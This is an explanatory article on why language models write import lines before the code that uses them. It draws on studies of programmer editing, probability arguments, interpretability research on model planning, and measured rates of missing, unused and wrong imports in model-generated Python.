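# Import statements and dependency lists that language models write before the code that uses them

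## What are imports and dependency lists, and when do people write them?

An import statement is a line in a source file that makes code from another module available in that file. Most programs need import statements because they use code that other people have published. A dependency list is a project file, or a block at the top of a source file, that names the packages someone must install before the imports will work. Imports usually go at the top of the file, above the code that uses them, and some languages require this. Programmers still add many of them late, once they know what the code needs. A large language model, the kind of system behind AI coding assistants, produces text in order from the first word to the last. When it writes a whole file that way, it has to name the libraries before it has written any code that uses them.

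### What an import does

The Python script below prompts the user for the address of a web page, downloads the page and saves its links in a file that a spreadsheet program can open.

```python
import csv
import time

import requests
from bs4 import BeautifulSoup

page = requests.get(input("Page address: "))
soup = BeautifulSoup(page.text, "html.parser")
with open("links.csv", "w", newline="") as f:
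    writer = csv.writer(f)
    for link in soup.find_all("a"):
        writer.writerow([link.get_text(), link.get("href")])
```

The imports form the header of the file and everything below them is the body. When Python reaches `import csv`, it checks whether the program has already loaded a module of that name. If not, it searches a list of folders, which normally includes the script's own folder, the standard library (the modules that come with Python) and the folder for installed packages. It then runs the module's code from top to bottom, keeps the result in memory and attaches it to the name `csv`, so that line 10 can call `csv.writer`. Line 5 loads `bs4` in the same way but makes only `BeautifulSoup` available, which turns the text of a web page into something a program can search.

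An import therefore runs the module author's code, whether or not the file uses the module. This script never uses `time`, so line 2 is an unused import, and the script works equally well without it.

An import that Python cannot find stops a script sooner than an import that someone forgot to write. If Python cannot find `bs4`, the script stops at line 5, before any of the body has run. If someone deletes line 1, which imports `csv`, the script prompts for an address, downloads the page and creates an empty `links.csv` before it stops at line 10, where `csv` is undefined.

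In C, a line such as `#include <stdio.h>` makes the compiler insert the text of the named file at that point before compiling the program. In JavaScript, a line such as `import fs from "node:fs"` gives the file access to another module, which the JavaScript engine loads before running any of the importing file.

Languages differ in how strictly they control where imports go. The Java and Go compilers reject an import that comes after the first declaration in the file, and the Go compiler also rejects unused imports. C allows an include anywhere, as long as the declarations it brings in come before the code that needs them. JavaScript allows import statements anywhere at the top level of a file, and the engine processes them before it runs the other code, so code on the first line can use something imported on the last.

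Python also allows imports almost anywhere in a file, so a programmer or a model could write `import csv` directly above the line that calls `csv.writer`. Only imports from `__future__`, which switch on certain language features, must come before other code. *PEP 8*, Python's style guide (van Rossum, Warsaw and Coghlan, 2001), says that imports are "always put at the top of the file", with the standard library first, then third-party packages, then the project's own modules. But this is advice about layout, and the guide tells programmers to depart from it where it would make code harder to read. *Chapter 4* of an Imperial College London course on Python (Wang) gives students a practical reason to put imports at the top, which is that they can find everything in one place.

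### Dependency lists, registries and two kinds of name

The modules `csv` and `time` come with Python, while `requests` and `bs4` do not. Anyone who wants to run the script on a new machine has to install them, and a file called `requirements.txt` can name what to install:

```
requests
beautifulsoup4
```

Python's installer, pip, reads the list and downloads each package from PyPI, the main public registry for Python. JavaScript projects keep their list in `package.json` and usually install from the npm registry. Anyone who creates an account can publish to either registry without approval, and with few exceptions the first person to claim an unused name gets it. An installer downloads whatever the registry holds under the name it is given.

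An entry can also restrict the version, as `requests>=2.31` does. Packages have their own dependencies, so the two lines above install more than half a dozen packages. A lock file records the exact version of each one, usually with a checksum, so that another machine can install the same set. People normally write the dependency list themselves and generate the lock file with a tool, which has to look up the packages in the registry. A person or a model can type any name into `requirements.txt`, including the name of a package that the tool cannot find and therefore cannot lock.

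A single Python script can also list its dependencies in a comment block at the top, which can come before the imports.

The second line of the list is `beautifulsoup4`, although the script imports `bs4`. `beautifulsoup4` is the package name, under which the registry stores the software, and `bs4` is the module name, which the package's author chose for the code inside. PyPI does not require the two names to match, and they differ for several popular packages. Programmers install `Pillow` but import `PIL`, for example, and install `scikit-learn` but import `sklearn`. No general rule converts one name to the other, so a programmer has to know both or look them up, and guessing causes errors in dependency lists. Mismatches are less of a problem in JavaScript, where an import of an installed package normally uses the registry name.

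People often fill in the dependency list after writing the code. Running `npm install` with a package name installs the package and adds it to `package.json`. `pip install` doesn't update `requirements.txt`, so the programmer has to remember to do it.

### The same file in five edits

A person might have arrived at the twelve-line script as follows.

1. She types `import requests` and two lines that download a page and print its text.
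2. The printout is a mass of markup. She writes a line that calls `BeautifulSoup` and a loop that prints each link, runs the script, and gets an error because Python does not know the name. She goes back up and adds `from bs4 import BeautifulSoup`.
3. The download seems slow, so she adds `import time` and a few lines that measure how long it takes.
4. She decides that she wants the links in a spreadsheet and replaces the printing loop with the last four lines of the script. Her editor underlines `csv`, and she adds the import.
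5. The delay turns out to lie with the website. She deletes the timing code and forgets `import time`.

She wrote two of the four imports after the code that needed them, and she left `time` in the file after the code stopped using it. The finished file doesn't show this history. `import csv`, the last import she wrote, is now first because she sorted the header as the style guide recommends, and a reader can't tell that the code once used `time`.

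### What recordings of programmers show

The snapshots of a project that programmers store in version control software, called commits, may not show the real order in which they wrote the code. Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2024) point out in *Training Language Models on Synthetic Edit Sequences Improves Code Synthesis* that commits record when people save, and not necessarily the steps in which they write or think.

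In 2012 Negara, Vakilian and colleagues measured how many code changes never reach the version history, in *Is It Dangerous to Use Version Control Histories to Study Source Code*. They recorded 24 Java developers at work for 1,652 hours. For the 15 whose commits they could capture, later changes overwrote 37% of code changes before the next commit. Only 22% of the lost changes undid earlier changes or turned code into comments and back, so most of what was lost was real work. If the link script's author had committed only once, at the end, her timing code would have been lost in the same way, and the history would contain the leftover import without the code that explained it.

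Keystroke logs give more direct evidence of the order in which people write code. *CodeProcess Charts* (Shrestha, Leinonen and colleagues, 2022) plots every keystroke in a student's Python file against the position of the surviving text in the final version. A file typed straight through appears as a triangle, and one written out of order appears as scattered blocks. The 81 submissions, from 15 students, include both patterns. One student wrote a payroll calculation roughly from top to bottom, then went back and changed many of the lines. Another moved back and forth through a small program that worked with numbers, and two instructors who watched the recording disagreed about whether this student was thinking ahead or had no plan. Typing straight through could mean that a student was copying a solution, but one capable student wrote a sorting program in nearly the same way, starting with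 the test cases and the surrounding structure.

Rau, Brown and Edwards (2025), in *Parse Tree Tracking Through Time for Programming Process Analysis at Scale*, measured how much students jump around in their code, using 274 Python files by 42 students in an introductory course. They located each keystroke's edit in the program's parse tree, a branching diagram of its grammar whose leaves are individual names and symbols. When students moved from one leaf to another, the path between them was at least five steps long in 58.8% of cases on average. This overstates how often students moved far in the text, since leaves five steps apart can be on the same line. Students jumped less while their code was grammatically incomplete, which the researchers attribute to people typing a construct such as a loop mostly in sequence until it is finished. Jumping had no detectable relation to the grade on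 a submission, so it does not seem to be just a habit of weak students.

Deletion matters as much as jumping here, because an import is left over when someone deletes the code that used it. Students eventually deleted 39.8% of the tree's nodes, ranging from 21.5% in the first assignment to 56.8% in the sixth. They deleted more outside functions than inside them. Imports normally sit outside functions, but Rau and colleagues attribute the difference largely to debugging and experimental code, and they do not report imports separately.

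Both of these studies follow beginners, who may work differently from experienced programmers. Brown, Mac and colleagues (2024), in *Writing between the lines*, found that novices writing Java rarely plan and often build new code by copying and adjusting what they have already written. The evidence on professionals is more limited but consistent with this. *Edit-Run Behavior in Programming and Debugging* (2021) covers 28 hours of open-source work by 11 professional developers, who alternated between changing code and running it. Each run could reveal a missing import.

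*Overwatch* (Zhang, Bajpai and colleagues, 2022) used 335,687 file versions logged from the editors of 12 professional developers to learn which edits tend to follow which. In its main example, a developer adds a property to a class, then a matching parameter to the constructor further down (the code that sets up a new object), then the line that connects the two. Developers can make these three changes in any order. The patterns were regular enough for the system to predict edits in later recordings with 78% precision. Using a library and then adding its import is the same kind of sequence, except that the second edit is above the first.

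None of these studies measures imports separately, and there seems to be no published measurement of how often people add them late. The claim that people add many imports after writing the code rests on their general pattern of jumping around a file and deleting code, and on how readily an editor or a failed run exposes a missing name. It will not hold for every file. Someone who starts each data analysis with the same few libraries writes the imports first, and many students in the Rau study began by pasting in starter code.

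### How a language model writes the file

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text: a word, part of a word, a bracket. Given a request and whatever text it has produced so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software around the model picks one, appends it and repeats the calculation on the longer text. This is front-to-back generation, also called autoregressive generation. For a file with its imports at the top, the probability of the whole splits into two factors:

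P(file | request) = P(header | request) × P(body | request, header)

The vertical bar means "given". The body depends on the header, which is already fixed, while the header can depend only on the request and any text before the file. In the link script, a model has to write `import csv` before any code that saves a spreadsheet. It can't remove the import if it then prints the links to the screen instead, or go back and add the import if it reaches line 10 without it.

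*From Interface to Inference* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this procedure with human coding, in which people revise earlier decisions and insert missing pieces as they go. The restriction applies within one continuous stretch of output. A coding agent (a model that can operate tools) can reopen the file and change its header, but it does so by generating more text, such as a replacement line, and it normally writes that text front to back as well.

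Programmers and agents can also pass the finished file to a linter, a program that checks source code for errors and style problems without running it. For the link script, a typical linter reports that line 2 imports `time` but nothing uses it. If line 1 is removed, it reports that `csv` is undefined. Linters can also enforce the position of imports. The rule described in Astral's *module-import-not-at-top-of-file (E402)* flags imports that come after other code, with an exception for lines that change where Python looks for modules. A companion rule, Astral's *import-outside-top-level (PLC0415)*, flags imports inside functions and classes, partly because an invalid import there goes unnoticed until something calls the function or creates an object from the class. Piterbarg and colleagues note that linters can miss more complex errors, particularly in languages such as Python and JavaScript,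 where much about a program's names and values is determined only while it runs.

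## Does a model know what it will use when it writes the imports?

In theory, a model with exact probabilities would produce the same files, equally often, whether it wrote the imports or the body first. Real models only approximate those probabilities, and they write the imports when they have the least text to go on. Experiments on poems, grammar and short programs show that some models prepare a word before they write it, usually only a few tokens ahead. No published study seems to have tested this on import lines.

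### A perfect predictor can write the header first

Let I stand for the header and B for the body, and take the request as fixed. The chain rule of probability gives two ways to calculate the probability of the whole file:

P(I, B) = P(I) × P(B | I) = P(B) × P(I | B)

A model that writes a file front to back produces the imports I and then the code B, following P(I) × P(B | I). A programmer who writes the code and then adds the imports follows P(B) × P(I | B). The two products are equal for every possible file, so if the probabilities are exact, neither order produces more mismatches than the other.

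*Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves the general version, in which the tokens of a text can come in any fixed order. Each conditional probability is the probability of the tokens so far divided by the probability of the tokens before the latest one. Multiplying these ratios cancels everything except the probability of the complete text.

Trained models come close to this for some orders. Luo and colleagues trained 27 small models on neuroscience papers, some forward, some backward and some in a scrambled order. The forward and backward models predicted the same texts almost equally well, though the forward ones were consistently slightly better. The scrambled models did much worse. *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler, 2024) reports a similar forward advantage in every human language tested. In a 405-million-parameter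 model, the prediction error was 0.76% higher backward than forward for English and 2.65% higher for French.

They list computer code among the things still to test. Even then, we would learn little about imports from a result for reversed code, because a model that writes the body first would still write each line forward and only swap the order of two blocks of text.

### The order changes where the uncertainty falls

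Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. Entropies follow a chain rule of their own:

H(I) + H(B | I) = H(B) + H(I | B)

The totals are equal, but the parts can be very different. H(I | B), the uncertainty about the header given the body, is close to zero. Anyone who knows Python can read `requests.get`, `BeautifulSoup` and `csv.writer` in the body of the link script and write the three imports. The remaining uncertainty is about the order of the lines and whether the author left in an unused import such as `import time`.

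H(I) is the uncertainty about the header given only the request. A request to save a page's links for a spreadsheet program is compatible with `csv`, with the data-analysis library pandas, and with several packages that write Excel files. The model could also download and search the page in several ways. If it writes the header first, it has to make all these choices there. Compared with writing the body first, this makes the body easier to predict by exactly as much as it makes the header harder.

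Papadopoulos and colleagues illustrate this with the multiplication table, written as equations such as 3 × 4 = 12. Someone reading forward cannot predict either factor, but can then predict both digits of the answer with certainty. Someone reading backward is uncertain about the 2, less uncertain about the 1, and uncertain again about the 4, but can then predict the 3 with certainty. The total uncertainty is the same in both directions.

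A model may still find one direction harder to calculate. To get the exact probability of a header, it would have to add up the probabilities of every body that could follow:

P(I) = Σ P(I, B), summed over all bodies B

Models do not compute this sum. They have to estimate the result with the fixed amount of calculation they perform for each token. Choosing imports for code that is already written is closer to looking them up. Lin, Jaech and colleagues show in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* that for some kinds of text, the probability of the next symbol is so hard to compute that no front-to-back model of practical size can represent it, however much data and computing power go into training.

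Papadopoulos and colleagues produced a milder case by training models on pairs of prime numbers and their products. An ideal predictor would have a total error of 17.64 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) in either direction. The forward model, which had to multiply the primes, reached 22.2 nats. The backward model reached 30.2 nats because it had to factor the product, which is much harder.

Choosing imports is rarely as hard as factoring, because many requests name a library or describe a job that nearly everyone does with the same one. Imports are difficult to choose when the need for them becomes apparent only partway through the code, like the timing problem that led the link script's author to import `time`.

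Real models also get imports wrong when the body is already there. *Delulu* (2026) is a benchmark of invented names in code completion, in which models see the text on both sides of a gap and fill it in. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters got 77.1% of the import gaps right on its first attempt, compared with 85.1% to 90.6% for the other types of gap. The paper's explanation is that surrounding code often reveals a missing variable or parameter, while a model has to have memorized which modules exist.

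### A worked example with one import

Suppose many people each write a file for the same task, which they could solve with or without `re`, Python's module for searching text with patterns. Of their files, 57% import `re` and use it, 3% import it without using it, and 40% do neither.

A perfect model that samples from these probabilities writes `import re` in 60% of its files. It uses `re` in 95% of those files (57 out of 60) and never uses it without the import. Its files therefore match the human ones, including the 3% with an unused import.

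Suppose a model also imports `re` in 60% of files, but its code matches its header less reliably. It uses `re` in 90% of the files that import it and in 5% of the files that don't. Unused imports then appear in 60% × 10% = 6% of files, and missing imports in 40% × 5% = 2%. The rate of unused imports is twice that of the human files, which had no missing imports at all, even though the model's headers on their own look exactly like human ones.

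| How the files came about | Import and use `re` | Import only | Use only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, or a perfect model that samples | 57% | 3% | 0% | 40% |
| Less reliable model that samples | 54% | 6% | 2% | 38% |
| Either model, always taking the likeliest option | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The uncertainty about whether a human-written file imports `re` is 0.971 bits before the body exists and 0.157 bits once we know whether the body uses `re`. The remaining 0.157 bits come entirely from files that import `re` without using it.

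The last row of the table shows the results when the software running the model always picks the most likely token, which programmers often do to get repeatable output. Importing `re` is more likely than not, and so is using it afterward, so every file does both. This eliminates the errors, but also the 40% of solutions that didn't use `re`.

Taking the most likely option can also increase the number of unused imports. Suppose that for another task, 25% of human-written files import `os` and use it, 35% import it without using it, and 40% do neither. Importing `os` has a probability of 60%, so the model always imports it. Most files that import `os` don't use it, so the model never uses it. Every file it writes therefore has an unused import, although the most common kind of human-written file doesn't import `os` at all.

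The example treats the use of `re` as one choice, but in real code it could come up on any line, and a 0.1% chance on each of fifty lines adds up to about 5%. Also, if a model has written half of a line that makes sense only with a call to `re`, `re` is the most likely next token even without the import, so always taking the most likely token won't prevent the error.

Small error rates also add up across a header. If a file needs ten imports and the model gets each one right 98% of the time, independently of the others, about 18% of files will have at least one error (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Bringing that down to 1% would require 99.9% accuracy on each import. Real errors are probably not independent, since a model that misjudges the task may get several related imports wrong at once, which would concentrate the same number of errors in fewer files.

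### How the header shapes the body

A good model avoids most mismatches because it conditions the body on the header. For the same reason, a badly chosen import can lead to code that uses it. If the perfect model in the example imported `re` in 80% of files instead of 60%, but still used it 95% of the time afterward, only 4% of files would have an unused import. The main effect would be to raise the share of files that use `re` from 57% to 76%, and a linter would not flag the import in those files.

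Something like this seems to happen with NumPy, Python's main library for numerical arrays. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) reports that in 35% to 45% of the benchmark tasks for which models imported NumPy, the reference solution did not use it. Models often used it for simple calculations. Writing the import first may have made the models more likely to use NumPy in the code, or a habit from training may have produced both the import and the code. These figures are consistent with either explanation.

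More direct evidence that earlier text steers later code comes from comments. *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (2026) compares many C programs that a model wrote for the same sorting task. The programs often diverged at a word in a comment, such as "standard", "merge" or "custom", and the code below then had a different structure. In many programs, the model began an elaborate merging procedure, never used it, and ended by calling C's built-in sorting function. Like an unused import, the abandoned code stayed in the file after the model took a different approach.

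*Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) describes attempts to predict later tokens from the internal state of Llama and Qwen models as they generated random samples. The predictions got much worse for tokens further ahead, but improved as the models' own output accumulated. This suggests that later code is hardest to predict when a model writes the imports, because it has not yet produced any code.

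Training may add to the difficulty. A model ordinarily learns to predict each token of an existing text from the true tokens before it, a method known as teacher forcing. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* that this can make later tokens too easy to learn from and earlier ones too hard. When a model learns to predict `csv.writer`, `import csv` is already in the text above, so the model gets plenty of practice at following a header but less help with working out which header the code will need. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes the consequence when the model later writes on its own: an early mistake replaces the correct text it always had in training, and further errors follow.

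Bachmann and Nagarajan demonstrated the problem on an artificial path-finding task, where a model can find the first step only by looking ahead. Imports are easier to get right, because the request gives clues and the same popular headers appear many times in training data.

*Hot or Cold?* (2023) ranks the tokens in each code snippet by how badly a model predicted them. On average, the first token of a line was harder to predict than about 70% of the tokens in its snippet, and the first token of a new block was harder than about 80%. An import line almost always begins with `import` or `from`, so the hard part to predict is probably the module name that comes next.

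### What would count as planning

Imports can match the code that follows even if the model didn't anticipate that code when it wrote them. The request may have led to both. For example, a model can respond to the word "spreadsheet" when it writes `import csv` and again when it writes `csv.writer`. Or the imports may have led the model to write code that uses them. Planning in the stricter sense means that something in the model represented the later call and influenced the import.

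Researchers look for this knowledge in a model's activations, the numbers it calculates at each token as the text passes through its layers. The two main methods are probes and interventions. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something from the activations, such as a word the model will write later. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. In an intervention, researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes. If it does, that is evidence that the activations help cause the output.

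*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) gives a reason to be cautious about probes. A model may compute something specifically for later use, which the paper calls pre-caching, or information that helps with the current token may also happen to be useful later, which it calls breadcrumbs. A model that writes `import csv` probably has activations related to tables and rows. These help it choose `csv`, and a probe could use them to predict `writer` even if the model had computed nothing specifically for later use.

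Wu and colleagues found little pre-caching in the small model GPT-2 and more in larger models. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) finds support for breadcrumbs in Google's Gemma 2. The parts of the activations that training had shaped for later tokens contributed less to predicting those later tokens than the parts shaped for the immediate next token did.

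How far ahead a model's activations reveal what it will write depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) compressed activations into short codes and measured how much the codes from before an answer had in common with later ones. The overlap extended further ahead in tasks that required looking ahead, and stayed close to the next token where only local grammar mattered. The models also kept information about correct answers that they did not give. If the same happens with imports, a model that has written `import csv` may still hold information about a solution that uses pandas.

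### Probes on code

Several groups have trained probes to predict whether code will work. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) applied one to the model's activations on the prompt, before it had written any code, and could predict whether the code would be correct. But prompt length alone also predicted correctness better than guessing, so such a probe may partly be detecting how hard the task is.

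In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) extended the idea to agents that read files, edit code and run tests over many steps. They recorded 22,714 runs by two models on 1,231 tasks and trained probes to predict whether the program would parse, whether it would pass its tests, whether fewer tests would fail than at the start, and whether the agent would break something that had worked. The probes did better than chance up to about 25 steps ahead.

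The probes predict how edits turn out. They do not show which lines the agent will write, let alone which modules it will import. Their accuracy falls quickly with distance. It was measured as AUC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is guessing. For one of the models, the AUC for predicting whether the tests would pass was about 0.77 on one benchmark and 0.82 on the other at the time of an edit, and about 0.55 and 0.65 at a distance of 25 steps.

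The probe could also have predicted later results without any foresight by the agents. Silva and colleagues labeled each step with the result of the most recent edit. The median run had only two edits in its 52 steps, so the program 25 steps later could often have been unchanged, or slightly changed with the same fault. A probe that recognizes hard tasks would also do well. The researchers say that their results concern what the activations represent and do not establish that the agents use that information.

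### Interventions on code and language

The most relevant experiment on code is by Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognizable word or idea. They count a feature as planning for a later token if it meets two criteria:

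- Future-token encoding: the feature promotes the later token, which is among the words the feature most strongly makes the model likely to write.
- Precursor influence: when researchers suppress the feature at an earlier position, the model changes the next token and at least one token in between, and no longer writes the later token at all.

A feature that promotes the later token but affects the output only just before that token appears counts as improvisation.

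Nainani and colleagues applied this to Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, on 60 short Python tasks from the MBPP benchmark that the model could solve. One task was to arrange a list of digits into the largest possible number. The model began with `digits.sort()`. Just before it wrote `digits`, a feature that promotes the later word `sort` was already active, and this feature influenced the choice of `digits`. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model began with `max_num = 0` instead, looked for the largest single digit, and failed the tests.

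Their method clearly showed planning in 13 of the 60 tasks and improvisation in 11. The other 36 were ambiguous. In some of them, the planned word was already in the prompt, or suppressing a feature reduced the output to nonsense. The model switched between planning and improvisation on similar tasks, and even from one token to the next, and the researchers found no rule that predicted which it would do.

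A plan can also be wrong. Nainani and colleagues repeated the test on the base version of the model, which lacked the extra training to follow instructions. It solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. On the digits task, it planned toward `max` and never sorted the list. By analogy, a model writing its imports could plan to use an unsuitable library.

The distances were short. In the digits example, `sort` comes almost immediately after `digits`, and in another, the model wrote a comma in preparation for a `1` eight tokens later. But in the link script, the call to `csv.writer` is nine lines below the import.

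In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) have a model complete the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". The model has to write "a" or "an" before it writes "accountant", so the article depends on a word it hasn't written yet, just as an import depends on a later call.

They require two kinds of influence. In forward planning, a representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the same representation causes the model to write earlier text that suits the word. Backward planning is the important kind for imports, because a representation of the later call to `csv.writer` would have to help produce `import csv`.

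Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All of them usually wrote "a" where it was correct, but only the largest wrote "an" correctly more than 80% of the time, and the two smallest always wrote "a". When the researchers switched off features for words such as "accountant", models that had correctly written "an" became less likely to write it. When they amplified those features fivefold in cases where models had failed to write "an", it became more likely. Neither change had much effect where "a" was correct. If imports work similarly, a model could write the most popular ones by default and would need a plan mainly for the unusual ones.

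The results were weaker over longer distances. The researchers had the models complete rhyming couplets and altered the activations at the end of the first line to favor a different rhyme. The larger models often switched to the new rhyme, so they were doing forward planning. But the words they wrote before it did not suit the new rhyme any better than the original words did. Even at 14 billion parameters, the models rarely planned several tokens ahead.

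In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for where language models store the plan for a rhyme. They tested 14 models from three families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break, before the second line began. They then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. When they did this at every layer, Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in 67% of cases, and none of the other 13 models did so in more than 7%.

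In most of the other models, replacing the activations at the last word of the first line did change the rhyme. These models apparently used that word directly when they produced the rhyme, rather than a plan stored at the line break. A model that writes code could use the request in the same way, once for the import and again for the call.

All of these interventions used models much smaller than the leading ones of late 2026. Larger models may well plan further ahead, since planning increased with size in the Qwen-3 models and earlier work at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku chose rhyming words before starting a line. But size is not the only factor, because Ma and Rui's 70-billion-parameter model showed no plan at the line break while a 27-billion-parameter one did.

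### An experiment on import lines

*No More Import Errors* (2026), the closest work on import lines themselves, restricts a model to imports that exist in a given project. It addresses whether an import is valid, not whether the model has prepared for the code below it. The methods of Nainani, Hanna, Ma and their colleagues could be adapted to test for that preparation.

A suitable experiment would use pairs of requests that differ in one detail, such as whether to save a list of links for a spreadsheet program or as JSON. The model would normally import `csv` for one and `json` for the other, and later call `csv.writer` or `json.dump`. Researchers would record the activations just before the model writes the module name and train a probe to predict the later call. They would need to test the probe on tasks it had not seen and compare it with a probe trained only on the words of the request.

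Researchers would need to suppress a feature that promotes `writer`, the later call, and see whether `import csv` disappears. If it does, a representation of the later code has influenced the import. Suppressing a feature for `csv` wouldn't show this, because `csv` is the next token and the model has to predict it anyway.

Researchers would then have to repeat the test with `import csv` forced back into place. Otherwise the call to `csv.writer` might disappear just because the import was gone, and the result would look like evidence of a plan even if the model was only writing code to match its imports. Imports that a model writes for almost any task, possibly including NumPy, would serve as a control because they don't require a plan.

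A simpler experiment needs no access to activations. Researchers could add an import to a header or remove one, have the model write the body many times, and count how often it uses the module. That would give measured values for the 90% and 5% in the worked example. It would show how closely the body follows the header, but not how the model chose the header.

### Reasoning or drafting before the file

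Many systems generate reasoning before they write the file, and a user can also ask for an outline or a draft first. If D stands for that earlier text, the model chooses its header from P(I | D) rather than from the request alone. If the final body follows a full draft of the code, that draft lowers the uncertainty about the header from H(I) to nearly H(I | B). In the example with `re`, it would drop from 0.971 bits to 0.157.

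A vague plan helps the model choose imports less than a specific one does. "Download the page and save the links" leaves the choice of libraries open, while "use `csv.writer` for the output" settles one of them. If the model first drafts a complete file, it still writes the draft's imports before any of the code, so only the second version's imports benefit from the draft. The model may also copy an unused import from the draft into the second version.

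Models seem to choose their approach to short programs early in their reasoning. *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026) reports tests of four models on the 164 Python problems of the HumanEval benchmark. The models had settled on an approach within the first 10% to 20% of their reasoning, and 85% to 88% of the reasoning tokens came after that point. The later reasoning sometimes replaced a correct solution with a faulty one, and correcting for this raised the score of one 32-billion-parameter model from 64.6% to 78.2%. HumanEval solutions are single functions that rarely need more than the standard library, so a larger program could require more reasoning before its imports are clear.

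The reasoning can also come in the middle of the file. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) describes a method that measures the model's uncertainty at the start of each new line and, if it is high, has the model reason before continuing. At an import line, this could let the model work out what the code needs before it names a module.

Another approach is to separate choosing the imports from writing the code. *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) describes a system in which one component looks up the libraries' documentation and writes instructions that include the import statements, and a second component has to follow those instructions when it writes the program. The imports still come before the rest of the code, but they are based on documentation as well as the request. The second component can still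 depart from its instructions, so the system compiles and checks the result.

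## How often are imports in model-written code unused, missing or wrong?

About one in eleven of the Python snippets that ChatGPT wrote in everyday conversations had an unused import. More than four in five files that use fast-changing frameworks had at least one import error. Most of those errors involve names or locations that the current library doesn't have, so writing the code in another order would not have prevented them. Missing imports are harder to count, because the common tools don't separate them from other undefined names. No published study seems to compare how often people and models get imports wrong on the same tasks.

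### One hundred files checked by hand

Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues give the most detailed count in *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*. They wanted programs whose libraries change often, so they chose frameworks for building applications on language models, such as LangChain, AutoGen and CrewAI. They picked 100 of about 400 public GitHub projects, used ChatGPT to turn each program into a written task, corrected the tasks by hand, and gave them to models including Mistral and DeepSeek.

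Two annotators compared the 100 resulting files with the libraries' documentation and the original programs. They went through 25 files together to settle the categories, then classified the other 75 separately. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.86, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect. They found 228 import errors in 84 of the 100 files, an average of 2.7 per faulty file.

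| Kind of error | Example | Errors | Files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong path | `from langchain.chat_models import ChatOpenAI`, although the class is in `langchain_openai` | 93 | 81 |
| Missing import | Code that uses AutoGen without `import autogen` | 79 | 54 |
| Hallucinated import | `from openai import OpenAIGym`, a class that does not exist | 28 | 25 |
| Deprecated import | `import openai`, where newer code has `from openai import OpenAI` | 17 | 17 |
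| Unused import | `import requests` in a script that never uses it | 11 | 9 |

A wrong path means that the model named a real library and a real class but gave the wrong location for the class. Of the 84 faulty files, 81 had at least one wrong path, so the headline figure of 84% mostly reflects this error.

The hallucinated imports include more than invented package names. `OpenAIGym`, for example, is an invented class in a real package, so nobody could register it as a package. The 28 cases are therefore weak evidence of how often models invent packages.

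The deprecated import example is also less clear-cut than the others. `import openai` still works in current versions of the library, but the old style of call that usually follows it fails.

These rates apply to libraries whose module structure changes every few months. *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (2025) reports that models generally produced valid and appropriate imports for a broad set of Python questions from Stack Overflow.

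### Which errors could the order of writing explain?

Writing imports before the code that uses them could explain the missing and unused imports, which account for 90 of the 228 errors, or 39%. The other 138 are wrong paths, hallucinated imports and deprecated imports. Writing the body first would have settled whether the code needed `ChatOpenAI`, but the model could still have imported the class from its old location.

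Majdoub and colleagues asked a newer model, GPT-5.2, for a LangChain program that answers questions about a PDF file. It wrote about 60 lines with seven imports, three of which don't work with the current version of LangChain because the classes have moved to other modules. The model chose suitable components and imported `ChatOpenAI` from the right module, but its header mixed the library's old layout with the new one, as one might expect from a model trained on years of code written for different versions.

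Whether an import path is correct depends on the library's version. The annotators checked imports against the current documentation, so some of the code they marked as faulty could have run with an older version of LangChain.

The 39% is closer to an upper limit on the effect of writing order than to an estimate of it, because some of the missing imports were of core parts of the frameworks. If a request names AutoGen, it is easy to predict before writing the code that it will need `import autogen`, so leaving that line out looks more like a simple slip, or unfamiliarity with the framework, than a failure to foresee the code.

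The same paper also reports results for five models on 300 tasks that use LangChain, AutoGen, CrewAI and two similar frameworks. The counts below are for models that received only the task, without the documentation-lookup system described earlier.

| Model | All library errors | Missing imports | Unused imports | Missing and unused, as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 168 | 29 | 27 | 33% |
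| DeepSeek-V3 | 196 | 36 | 19 | 28% |
| Qwen3 | 212 | 31 | 28 | 28% |
| Mistral | 302 | 38 | 53 | 30% |
| Llama 3 | 339 | 53 | 44 | 29% |

Mismatches between the imports and the code that follows them made up close to 30% of errors for both models, although Llama 3 made twice as many errors as GPT-5. GPT-5 had 42% fewer mismatches than Llama 3 and 54% fewer errors of other kinds, so it was better both at matching imports to code and at knowing the libraries.

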